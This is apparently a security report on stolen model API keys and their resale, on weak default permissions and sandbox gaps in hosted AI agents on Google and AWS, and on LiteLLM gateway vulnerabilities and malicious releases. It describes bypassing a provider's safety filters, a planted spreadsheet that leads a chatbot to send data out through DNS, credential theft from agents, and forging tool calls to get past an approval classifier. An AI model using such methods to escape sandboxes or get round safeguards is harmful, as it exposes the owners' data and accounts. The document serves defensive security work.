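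In a civil case, Microsoft alleges that the defendants used stolen keys and custom software to bypass the safety filters of its Azure OpenAI Service and generate thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Information Security Buzz describes three tiers in the network: creators who wrote the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who made the content. According to the complaint, three of the seven listed users did not appear to generate anything that broke Microsoft's terms. They may simply have wanted cheap or anonymous access.

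By early 2026 the resale business had become more open. Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers a campaign that Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar and connected with silver.inc, a site in the resale trade. The evidence for the connection is partly circumstantial and includes name servers and email settings that silver.inc shared with another site, and a hosting company with thousands of abuse reports.

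Google's November report describes a further division of labour, in which some criminals break into accounts and others run the resale gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers". One of these services offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while charging almost $1 million in model costs to a single victim company. It would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to cover that sum, but it could set almost any price because it didn't pay for the models.

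A low price alone doesn't prove theft. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions a reseller on criminal forums that charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese model, which is 95% less than the official API's price of $1.12. But GLM is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own servers, and the reseller may have had a cheaper but lawful way to supply it. That can't explain cheap access to Claude or GPT, because only the developers and their cloud partners can run those models.

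Some of the demand for stolen access comes from individual users who buy it from resellers, and some appears to come from distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenCode and CommandCode, two of the platforms breached in October, attributed their incidents to distillation attempts. Distillation requires a very large number of replies from the best available models. The 800,000 requests in the Wiz case would fit either distillation or a busy resale service, and Read and McCarthy do not say which it was.

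### Attacks that run on someone else's key

Criminals can also use stolen access to run further attacks. Pogorelec reports on research by the security company Bitsight, which followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. One seller advertised an agent that searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The buyer gives the agent stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a list of targets and a budget, and the owners of the keys pay for the scans.

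The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 scanned systems, but Bitsight could not verify this. Bitsight directly observed only the advertisement, which shows that criminals see a market for such a tool, but not that the tool works or that many people have bought it.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Open models don't require a stolen key, so key theft can explain only part of the rise, and nobody has published an estimate of how large a part.

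Attackers can also get model access in other ways. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists intermediaries that accept cryptocurrency without checking identity and then fund an ordinary account with a model provider. It also lists free services that require at most a throwaway email address. Bitsight found that skilled forum members were turning to open models on rented servers, where no provider checks requests or bans accounts. Better protection of API keys would spare their owners a large bill but would probably not stop many of these attacks.

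### Harm beyond the bill

Sysdig pointed out in 2024 that a thief who uses up the account's quota can leave the owner's application without access to its model. If this happened to the refund assistant, customers' emails would go unanswered while the shop's developers looked for a fault in their code.

Stolen access can also expose data, but how much depends on the credential. SentinelOne's *The Convergence of Cloud Secrets & AI Risk* warns that a single key for a language model can give an attacker broad visibility into a company's datasets, prompts and outputs, but it cites no incident. The warning held for the exposed Google keys, which also gave access to stored files. However, a key that can only run models does not reveal earlier conversations.

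Cloud credentials are more dangerous in this respect because the same identity may have permissions for storage and other services. BeyondTrust describes a less obvious route through Bedrock's own API keys, which rely on a user identity that AWS keeps in the account. An attacker who creates an ordinary access key for that identity can keep using the account after the Bedrock key expires. BeyondTrust presents this as a possible attack, not one it observed.

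The victim may also be blamed for the thief's abusive requests, because they arrive with the victim's key and the model provider's records list them under the victim's account. If the provider suspends the account, the victim loses the service. If the thief has used it to attack other companies or generate illegal images, the victim may have to show that someone else sent the requests. This is difficult without a log of prompts and source addresses, and Bedrock does not log prompts unless the customer turns on logging.

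An attacker can use a model provider's API to hide communication with a computer they have already broken into. Malicious software usually needs to receive instructions and send back results. Defenders look for connections to unfamiliar addresses, but many companies now exchange encrypted traffic with model providers all day. In 2026, the security company Darktrace demonstrated in a laboratory that a provider's API could carry this communication in traffic that looks like normal use of a model. Blocking the provider's address would also block the company's own applications, so defenders have to check which program on which machine is making the requests and whether it has any reason to use a model.

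## Cloud permissions given to hosted agents

A developer can avoid storing many keys by letting a cloud platform host the agent. The developer uploads the agent's code, and the platform runs it under a cloud role, which Google calls a service account. The code gets temporary credentials from the metadata service, so the developer has no permanent cloud password to leak.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM [virtual machine] can access these credentials". This is also true of an ordinary web server, but its developers usually know in advance what code it will run. Many agents run code that a model writes during the task, sometimes after reading a document from a stranger. If an attacker influences that code, the damage depends largely on the permissions of the agent's identity. The developer may not have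 chosen those permissions, because hosting platforms supply defaults.

### Server-side request forgery and session tokens

An attacker can sometimes use server-side request forgery to get the credentials without running any code. The attacker makes a program in the cloud, such as an agent's tool or an AI gateway, fetch the metadata service's address and pass on the response.

Suppose the refund assistant had a tool that downloads customers' photos of damaged goods from a link. A customer could send the metadata service's internal address instead of a photo link. The customer can't reach that address from the internet, but the tool runs inside the cloud, so its request returns the role's credentials. If the assistant includes the response in its reply or in an error message, the customer can use the credentials from another computer until they expire.

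Session tokens block most attacks of this kind. A program must first send a special type of request to obtain a token, then present the token when it requests credentials. The photo tool can only download things, and the customer controls only the address, so the customer can't make the tool request a token. The protection fails if a tool also lets the attacker choose the type of request and the information sent with it. It also fails against an attacker who can run code on the machine, because that code can complete both steps.

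In November 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told AWS that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its new service for hosting agents, did not require session tokens. Without them, anyone who could forge a single request from an agent could obtain that agent's credentials. Unit 42 confirmed that the check was missing but did not report finding an agent with a request forgery flaw. The missing check is still surprising, since AWS developed session tokens for its ordinary virtual machines to prevent this attack. AWS has required session tokens on newly deployed agents since 14 February 2026.

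### The default identity on Google Vertex AI

Researchers studied Agent Engine, Google's service for hosting agents on its Vertex AI platform. Google has since renamed the service Agent Runtime and the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. A customer's agents run inside a project, Google Cloud's container for related resources. At the time of the research, all the agents in a project shared one service agent by default. A service agent is a type of service account that Google creates and manages.

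Unit 42's *Double Agents* tested how much that identity could access. The researchers built an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them to the caller. They deployed the agent in a controlled environment, called it, and tried the credentials on other services. The Hacker News covered the findings on 31 March 2026 in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts*.

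The credentials let them list and read every file in the project's Cloud Storage, whether or not the agent needed it. If the refund shop kept its backups and supplier contracts in the same project, an agent meant only to answer emails could have read them. The storage permissions that Unit 42 lists allow reading files but not changing or deleting them.

The same credentials worked on some of Google's own resources. Google keeps its agent service's software images (packages containing a program and everything it needs to run) in private repositories. An ordinary customer account could not open these repositories, but the service agent could download images from them and list others the researchers had not known about. In another Google-managed project, which the platform uses to run the customer's agent, the researchers found a build file that named internal Google storage. They tried to open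 one of the named locations but could not.

Google told Unit 42 that other controls stop the service agent from altering the production images. An attacker therefore could not have used this access to plant code in other customers' agents. The exposure of Google's private code is still a problem because someone could study it for further flaws.

The agent's token also had very broad OAuth scopes, which covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. Scopes only limit what a token can do. Google also checks whether the identity behind the token has permission to access the resource, and by default the service agent has no such permission in Google Workspace, so the scopes alone did not give access to anyone's email or documents. But if an administrator later gave the service agent access to some Workspace data, the scopes would not stop someone who stole the token from accessing that data.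 Customers could not narrow the scopes themselves.

Unit 42's researchers deployed their own malicious agent, so the study shows the damage a compromised agent could do, but not how an outsider would compromise one. The researchers suggest that an attacker might publish a useful-looking agent with hidden code and wait for companies to install it, but they report no case of this on Vertex AI. They also write that an attacker could compromise an entire Google Cloud environment, which goes well beyond the read access they demonstrated.

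### How an insider could take over the identity

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a January report from the security company XM Cyber, describes one way an attacker might get in. The attacker starts with access to an account that already has limited permissions in the customer's project. They could be a junior employee or someone who has stolen that employee's password.

Their first method requires permission to update an existing agent. The researchers hid code in a currency conversion tool and uploaded the new version. When someone used the tool, the code gave the researchers control of the machine running the agent, and they requested the service agent's credentials from the metadata service. These credentials let them read users' chats, the agent's stored memories and the project's files, none of which the original permission covered. The update process normally loads new code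 from cloud storage, but it accepted a public storage location in any account, so an attacker did not need storage permissions in the victim's project.

The second method uses Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads AI workloads over several machines. A user with only the standard read-only role, Vertex AI Viewer, could click a link in Google's web console and get a command line with full administrator rights on the main machine. From there, the researchers obtained credentials that could read and write data in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

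This second service agent also had permission to create tokens for other service accounts, which might have let an attacker take over much more of the project, but the researchers found that the scopes on its token blocked this. Narrow scopes thus limited the damage from overly broad permissions, whereas the scopes on Agent Engine would not have.

Google replied that both services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Its reply is easier to defend for the first method, because anyone who can update an agent can change what it does, and a company should give that permission only to people it trusts with the agent's data. The reply is much harder to defend for the second method, which gives someone with read-only access administrator rights on a machine.

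### What Google changed

After Unit 42 reported its findings, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they do. It also recommended that customers replace the default account with their own service account, which they can limit to the permissions an agent needs. Google has since changed how its development kit deploys agents, so the researchers' original code may no longer work, but that change alone doesn't reduce the default account's permissions.

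Google now offers a separate identity for each agent, which Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommends over shared service accounts. Such an agent starts with permission to call models, write logs, and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes, but not those of other agents. The developer has to grant access to anything else, such as a folder of invoices.

According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, Google ties each token for these identities to a certificate that the agent holds, and rejects the token if someone presents it from outside the agent's intended environment. Copying a token out of an agent, as the researchers did, is therefore much less useful, but malicious code that stays inside the agent can still use the agent's permissions. Developers can turn the protection off if agents need to share tokens, though Google strongly discourages this.

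Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announces that the new identity is generally available for agents on Agent Runtime. Developers have to select it when they create an agent; otherwise the agent runs as the shared service agent. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* notes that such an agent can access everything its service account can. Google sets the shared account's initial permissions, so a customer who keeps that account has to check Google's published list to find out what a compromised agent could read.

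### Credentials inside AgentCore's sandbox

AgentCore includes Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code a model writes, for example to add up figures in a spreadsheet. Each session runs in its own small virtual machine. The customer can give the interpreter a role and choose how much network access it has. Public mode allows connections to the whole internet, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's private network. AWS originally described the remaining option, sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access".

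Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* starts by noting that code in the sandbox could still read files in S3, AWS's storage service. It did so through the ordinary S3 API, so the role's credentials had to be available somewhere in the virtual machine. The researchers found them at the metadata service. AWS had added a filter that rejected code containing the service's address, but the filter looked for fixed strings, which the researchers easily disguised.

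Inside the sandbox, the credentials were useful mainly for S3, because the code could not connect to most other AWS services. Once the researchers had copied the credentials to their own computer, they could also use the role's other permissions. An employee allowed to run the interpreter could use this method to gain permissions the company never gave them.

The theft would also be hard to investigate. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, attributes the thief's actions to the interpreter, whose legitimate work may look similar. By default, CloudTrail doesn't record who ran code in the interpreter.

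### Getting data out through name lookups

An employee who runs code in the interpreter can read the result directly, but an outsider who gets code into it by planting instructions in a document usually needs the code to send the result out. A truly isolated sandbox would prevent that. BeyondTrust (2026) and Unit 42 separately found that sandbox mode still let code send data out through the Domain Name System (DNS).

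DNS translates website names into numerical addresses. The sandbox blocked connections to outside websites but still let programs look up their addresses. A lookup normally goes to a server run by or for the domain's owner. An attacker can therefore register a domain and make code in the sandbox look up names under it that contain stolen data. The attacker's server records each name and can send instructions back to the code in its replies, which should be addresses.

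BeyondTrust demonstrated the complete attack in its own AWS account. Its researchers put instructions in a spreadsheet that could lead a chatbot to write code that contacted their server. Once the code ran, they could send commands to the interpreter and receive the output entirely through DNS lookups. They used the interpreter's role to copy invented customer records, API keys and revenue figures from a storage bucket. Unit 42 ran a simpler test, sending a short piece of text out of the sandbox and confirming that its server received it.

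The channel worked in both demonstrations, but an attacker would still have needed a way to run code in a victim's interpreter. How much the attacker could steal would then depend on the interpreter's role.

### The starter toolkit's default role

AWS provides a starter toolkit that deploys an agent to AgentCore with a few commands and can create a role for it. Unit 42 found that many of this role's permissions applied across the whole AWS account. An attacker who compromised one agent could use them to:

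- read and alter the stored conversations of other agents
- download the software images of other agents and of unrelated programs
- run code in any code interpreter in the account
- start any other agent.

Permission to run code in other interpreters could give the attacker further access, because each interpreter has its own role. For example, an agent without access to the customer database could read it by running code in an interpreter whose role allows that access.

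The one obstacle to reading another agent's conversations was that the attacker had to know the identifier of its memory store. Unit 42 found this identifier in a file inside the other agent's software image, which the default role allowed the attacker to download. The researchers called the combined access "Agent God Mode". The name is a slight overstatement, since the role did not give an agent control over everything in the account, but one compromised agent could expose all the others.

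Other permissions that BeyondTrust lists in the toolkit's default role include read access to every S3 bucket, full access to the database service DynamoDB, and access to every secret in AWS Secrets Manager, where companies store passwords and API keys. An attacker with temporary credentials could use that last permission to obtain keys that remain valid for years.

A developer can also give an interpreter too much access by reusing a role made for another part of AgentCore. AWS lets developers assign the same role to the interpreter, the agent's main program and AgentCore's gateway. The gateway may need to read stored keys to call other services, but BeyondTrust argues that a code interpreter never needs to.

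### What AWS fixed and what it documented

AWS changed its software in response to two of these findings and only its documentation in response to the others.

| Finding | AWS's response | Situation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' credentials available without a session token | Software change, February 2026 | Newly deployed agents require a token; the browser and code tools may still accept requests without one |
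| Role credentials available to code in the interpreter | New documentation | Unchanged, as AWS considers this expected behaviour |
| Outside name lookups in sandbox mode | New documentation, then a software change in April 2026 | Blocked |
| Broad default role in the starter toolkit | A warning in the documentation | Customers have to create a narrower role for production |

AWS took more than seven months to fix the name lookups. BeyondTrust reported them on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced the problem within three days. It deployed a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, and on 23 December it told the researchers that it would change the documentation instead. AWS rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher who reported it a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS blocked the lookups on 15 April.

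AWS had argued that the Bedrock AgentCore sandbox needed address lookups to find S3. The eventual fix kept the lookups that S3 depends on and blocked the rest. When Gebala (2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*) tested the service on 26 April, code in sandbox mode could look up AWS addresses but not outside ones. Of the addresses he tried, it could connect only to S3.

Gebala also tested VPC mode, which AWS had recommended to customers who wanted complete isolation. Code in his private network could not connect to outside domain names but could still look them up. The lookups stopped only when he added a firewall for them, which AWS offers separately. Gebala didn't try to send stolen data through the lookups, but an attacker could probably do so, as with the old sandbox channel. A customer who moved from sandbox to VPC mode for better isolation without adding the firewall may therefore have reopened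 the gap that AWS closed in April.

Sonrai Security's *Global S3* shows that code in sandbox mode can also read and write S3 buckets in other people's AWS accounts, even if the interpreter has no role. An attacker can use a bucket to send commands to the code and collect the results. AWS intends the sandbox to reach S3, and Sonrai Security does not consider this access a vulnerability. AWS can't know which buckets each customer needs, so new restrictions could break legitimate applications.

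AWS's *Resource management* now describes sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services", which is more accurate than the original wording. AWS also offers customers an automatic settings check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it uses public or sandbox mode.

None of these researchers reports that criminals used the methods against a customer of Google or AWS. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* classifies the lookup problem as an AI incident, which suggests real harm. However, that classification is AI-generated, and the explanations attached to two of the news articles on the same page call the problem a hazard because nobody had reported any harm.

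### Who is responsible for the defaults

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. The provider protects the underlying infrastructure, and the customer decides what to run on it and which permissions to grant. AWS cited this model when it told Sonrai Security that customers are responsible for the roles they give to code interpreters.

The providers' argument is reasonable. Only the refund shop knows which files its assistant needs, and an assistant with no permissions couldn't look up an order. Code that reads from S3 also has to obtain credentials. AWS could make them harder to find, but an attacker who controls code in the interpreter can probably use any credentials that code can use.

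The researchers reply that many customers run whatever the provider sets up for them. Unit 42 criticises the starter toolkit for putting easy deployment ahead of least privilege. AWS warns that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system", but a developer who runs the toolkit gets a working agent and a message that deployment succeeded, and may never open the page with the warning. BeyondTrust found the same role in other open-source examples, so a developer can also copy it without using the toolkit.

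Neither company counted how many production agents use a default role, and the available evidence doesn't show how common this is. It's plausible that many do, because developers often leave API keys with full permissions.

The shared responsibility argument is weakest where customers could not have made a better choice. Customers who read that sandbox mode offered complete isolation had no reason to worry about name lookups. According to Unit 42, customers often gave sandboxed interpreters powerful roles because they trusted that description. Google's customers could replace the default service agent but could not narrow the OAuth scopes.

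Providers fix problems that they accept as faults in their code. For example, AWS (2026) released a new version of the AgentCore development kit because one of its functions for installing software was unsafe to use with text written by a model. Broad permissions are harder to classify as faults, because every component may be working as its designers intended. Providers also sometimes change their initial assessment of a problem. AWS said that name lookups in the sandbox were expected behaviour before it blocked them, and Google initially gave a similar answer about Maps keys that could access Gemini.

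A documentation change helps only the customers who read it and doesn't alter agents they have already deployed. Changing a default also protects customers who don't read the documentation, but it can break applications that rely on the old permissions. AWS avoided much of this problem by requiring session tokens for new agents and letting customers switch older agents over themselves. Google could likewise make its per-agent identities the default for new agents and let existing agents keep the shared account until their owners are ready to move.

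## AI gateways that hold many providers' keys

An organisation that uses several models in several applications can end up with many copies of its API keys. If the refund shop ran five applications and each used three model providers, it would have fifteen copies to manage, and after a leak its developers might have to find and replace five copies of the same key. An AI gateway keeps the three provider keys on one server and gives each application a virtual key that works only at the gateway. The shop can cancel one virtual key without disturbing the other applications.

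LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers, so developers can often switch models by changing a setting. Organisations also use it to enforce budgets, monitor usage and filter prompts, according to the Wiz study *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026). Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on.

### What an attacker finds on a gateway

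According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, someone who takes over a LiteLLM gateway can reach the keys for every provider, the prompts and replies that pass through, and the master key, which is LiteLLM's administrator credential. The prompts may contain customer data, source code and secrets that people have pasted in.

LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the value that decrypts them is on the gateway's server. The encryption therefore helps if someone steals only the database, but does little against someone who controls the server. Keys in the configuration file or the start-up settings are in plain text.

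Some organisations also use the gateway to connect agents to tools over MCP, so it holds OAuth tokens and other credentials for the services behind those tools. It usually has a cloud role as well.

### The administrator key in the setup guide

LiteLLM's setup guide gives an example master key, sk-1234, and tells operators to replace it before any real use. In February 2026 Wiz searched for LiteLLM gateways on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found 3,074. The example key worked on 294 of them, or 9.6%. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026), 191 of the 294 had no master key and would have accepted any key, while the other 103 still used the example key.

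Before version 1.82.0-stable, setting the master key also turned on authentication, so a gateway without one gave administrator access to anyone who could reach it.

The 9.6% figure covers only gateways that anyone can find on the internet. Gateways inside company networks may be configured better or worse, but outsiders can't directly try the example key on them. Wiz searched again in August and found more than 85,000 instances, most of which appear to be honeypots or test systems. The two counts can't be compared because a honeypot may accept the example key on purpose. Nobody has published a current figure.

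### From the gateway to the cloud account

A LiteLLM administrator can create a pass-through route, which forwards requests to an address the administrator chooses. LiteLLM doesn't check whether that address is internal. Shriki pointed a route at the metadata service and got back the temporary credentials for the gateway's cloud role. Session tokens didn't prevent this, because the pass-through feature also lets the administrator supply the extra information that the metadata service requires.

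This was a demonstration, and The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing it to a real gateway. It requires administrator access, but in February anyone could have gained that access on 294 gateways by trying the example key. Setting a new master key blocks access through the example key and doesn't require an upgrade.

LiteLLM has not changed the feature. Its maintainers regard administrators as trusted, and Shriki concedes that the behaviour is arguably intended. The project's security policy also excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as leaving the master key unset. This is a reasonable definition of a bug, but it does not help operators who have made such a mistake.

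### Flaws in LiteLLM's own checks

LiteLLM had several flaws that let people bypass its checks, so even a strong master key did not protect every gateway. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, includes two of LiteLLM's flaws from 2026 in its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

One of the two, CVE-2026-59822, was a check that failed open. LiteLLM's MCP connection accepts either a virtual key or an OAuth token meant for another service, such as GitHub. If a token was not a valid LiteLLM key, the software treated it as an OAuth token and let the request in. An intruder with a made-up token could therefore use any tool that the operator had opened to all users. LiteLLM's documentation recommends that setting for tools it considers low-risk, such as calendars and internal knowledge bases.

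The other, CVE-2026-42271, was in a function for testing a tool server's settings before saving them. The gateway starts some tool servers as programs on its own machine, and the test ran whatever command the settings contained. Running the test required a valid key, but a flaw in Starlette, a web toolkit that LiteLLM uses, could remove that requirement. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* mentions outside research linking the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combined the two flaws. LiteLLM fixed the test function in version 1.83.7 and the MCP check in 1.84.0, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

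Obsidian Security showed how an ordinary user of the LiteLLM gateway could become its administrator. Users can create their own virtual keys and attach a list of the requests each key may make. The list was meant to restrict the key, but LiteLLM also treated it as a grant of permission, so users could give their keys access to requests reserved for administrators. A second flaw then let users change the role in their own account record to administrator, and a third let them run code on the server. Obsidian Security reported all three flaws on 19 February 2026, and the complete set of fixes was released on 25 April. The company says the chain was possible because each layer of the software was built on the assumption that an earlier layer had already checked the request.

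Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes how someone with a read-only account could take over a server because LiteLLM did not check who was changing its configuration. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM's option to keep accepting requests when its database is unavailable. With the option on, if a database error prevented LiteLLM from checking a caller's key, it gave the caller the administrator's identity, although an application only needs to run models during a database failure.

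| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What the attacker gained | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Any made-up token | Tools open to all of the gateway's users | Real attacks (CISA's list) |
| CVE-2026-42271 | A valid key, or none when combined with the Starlette flaw, CVE-2026-48710 | Commands on the gateway's server | Real attacks (CISA's list, June 2026) |
| CVE-2026-47101, CVE-2026-47102 and CVE-2026-40217 together | An ordinary user account | Administrator access and code on the server | Researchers' demonstration |
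| CVE-2026-35029 | A read-only account | Control of administrator settings | Researchers' demonstration |
| Fallback during a database error | A database error, with the option switched on | The administrator's identity | Researchers' demonstration |
| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator access, or nothing if the gateway had no master key | Code in the gateway's container | None known by 20 November 2026 |

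### The dispute over CVE-2026-59821

LiteLLM lets administrators upload guardrails, short Python programs that check prompts and replies. Before version 1.82.0-stable, the function for testing a guardrail restricted what its code could do, but the function for saving one did not. Shriki calls the flaw root-level remote code execution. In Wiz's test, the code ran with full rights inside the gateway's container, the isolated environment that holds the gateway and its files. LiteLLM's maintainers rated the flaw's severity 2.1 out of 10, or Low.

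The components of that score, listed in OSV's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), show that the maintainers assumed an attacker needs high privileges and would have little effect on the gateway's data and operation. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* also assumes high privileges but rates the effect as high, for a score of 7.2 (Important). Red Hat used an older version of the scoring system, so the size of the gap between the scores means little. Its rating of the effect is more convincing, however, because code running inside the gateway can read its provider keys.

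The best argument for the lower score is that an administrator can run code on the gateway without the guardrail flaw, so the flaw would give a legitimate administrator almost nothing new. Obsidian Security ran code on a later release by registering a tool server for the gateway to start, and described this ability as a trade-off in LiteLLM's design.

But some people with administrator access weren't legitimate administrators. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) notes that a gateway without a master key could treat any caller as an administrator. In the same old versions, the first flaw Obsidian Security described let an ordinary user reach the guardrail functions directly. A Low rating is fair for a gateway with a proper master key and no other flaws, but operators still running a version older than 1.82.0 should not assume theirs meets those conditions.

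There is little sign that attackers exploited the flaw. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 9 July, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-59821*, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) still listed none on 20 November.

### Attacks on running gateways

In August, Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway. It believes the attacker probably got in through the tool-server test and the Starlette flaw. The attacker's code searched the gateway's start-up settings for provider keys, the master key and the database password, and sent them out. It later used the database password to copy the gateway's virtual keys and its model settings, which can include provider keys. The attacker also installed a cryptocurrency miner, deleted other criminals' miners, and added an SSH key to get back in later.

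An owner who replaced only the provider keys after this attack would have left the virtual keys working, and the attacker could have returned and stolen the new provider keys. Microsoft found that attackers had modified RAGFlow, a system that lets models search an organisation's documents, to copy each provider key as someone entered it. Anyone who responded to the leak by entering a new key would have given the attackers that one too.

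Over 90 days, Wiz saw attackers use both of the LiteLLM flaws on CISA's list against its honeypots, or decoy servers. One attacker installed a miner through the tool-server test and sent back a valid response, so the test appeared to succeed. Others read the master key from the running program's memory, because no file on the server contained it. Attackers also tried the example key from the setup guide and asked the model for its name, which helps them decide whether the access is worth stealing.

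Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* counted nearly 10,000 attack attempts on AI systems in another network of honeypots. Attackers were using a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. Some used hijacked model access to run agents that attacked other organisations. Honeypot results show that some attackers know where to look for LiteLLM's keys, but they can't show how many real gateways fell to the same methods.

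Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that on 12 June Darktrace saw an AWS server named LiteLLM-Proxy download a cryptocurrency miner and contact known mining systems. The intruder had compromised this server, which passed requests to Amazon Bedrock, but had not compromised Bedrock itself.

The keys on a gateway may be worth far more than the cryptocurrency an attacker could mine with it. Some attackers probably mine anyway because they run the same software on every server they break into. Mining is easy to notice because the server keeps contacting addresses that security companies already watch. A thief who copied the keys and left would be harder to spot, so mining may make up a larger share of known attacks than of all attacks.

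### The malicious releases of March 2026

An attacker can also get into many gateways at once by tampering with LiteLLM before people install it. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, where it was downloaded about three million times a day in March.

A group known as TeamPCP began that month's attack by compromising Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the altered scanner. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), this exposed a token, which the attackers used to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. Trend Micro points out that a scanner in a build system has the same access as the tools that publish the software.

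Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and ran its malicious code when the gateway started. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with a file that Python runs every time it starts, whether or not the program uses LiteLLM. Both versions searched the machine for credentials. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* lists environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, secrets from build systems and cryptocurrency wallets among the targets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* warned users that one of the receiving addresses resembled LiteLLM's own.

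Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available:

- SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) gives 40 minutes.
- CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* cites 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.
- Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*, from the day of the attack, says at least two hours.
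- LiteLLM's guidance covers installations up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

The actual period was probably about 45 minutes, since the exact download count covers a period of that length. LiteLLM had good reason to warn people about a longer period.

The number of organisations that lost credentials is less certain. In August CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build processes. It described these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification, so they are not a count of confirmed thefts. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

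### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM published malware again on 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's own account, which starts with the most ordinary kind of leak:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key for a platform the company used to run agents. Colleagues soon noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
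2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform, where agents had a GitHub token for proposing code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
3. The attacker used it to steal more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. With the owner's token, the attacker switched off the protections on the release repository and made it fetch a malicious package. One stolen token then started the release and another approved it.

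A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes more often. The attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but that would have left more traces in the logs.

The agent platform only needed to propose changes to certain repositories, but its token gave it full access to all of them. A narrower token would probably have stopped the attack at the second step, even with the master key still valid.

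In March the attackers had apparently uploaded their packages without using LiteLLM's release process. This time the official process built and signed the malware, so a user who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the malware took provider keys from the gateway's database and requested the machine's cloud credentials from the metadata service. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the theft to a file that Python runs at start-up, as in the second March release.

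The release was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. Packaged copies in other registries stayed up for almost another hour, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin, but the number of victims is probably much lower because downloads include automated and repeat installations. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could run. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

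These two attacks complicate the usual advice to update promptly. Operators who installed the newest version on 24 March or 21 October may have installed malware, but those who delayed updating in the spring still had the flaws that attackers were exploiting.

### Changing the model's reply

Someone who controls a gateway can steal keys and prompts. The gateway also carries the model's replies, including any tool calls, back to the application, so the attacker can write a tool call themselves without having to trick the model.

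Obsidian Security's researchers demonstrated this after taking over a LiteLLM gateway that connected Claude Code to its model. They ran Claude Code in auto mode, in which a classifier approves each tool call in place of the developer. They then added a callback to the gateway, which is code that LiteLLM runs on every request and reply but doesn't show on its administration screen.

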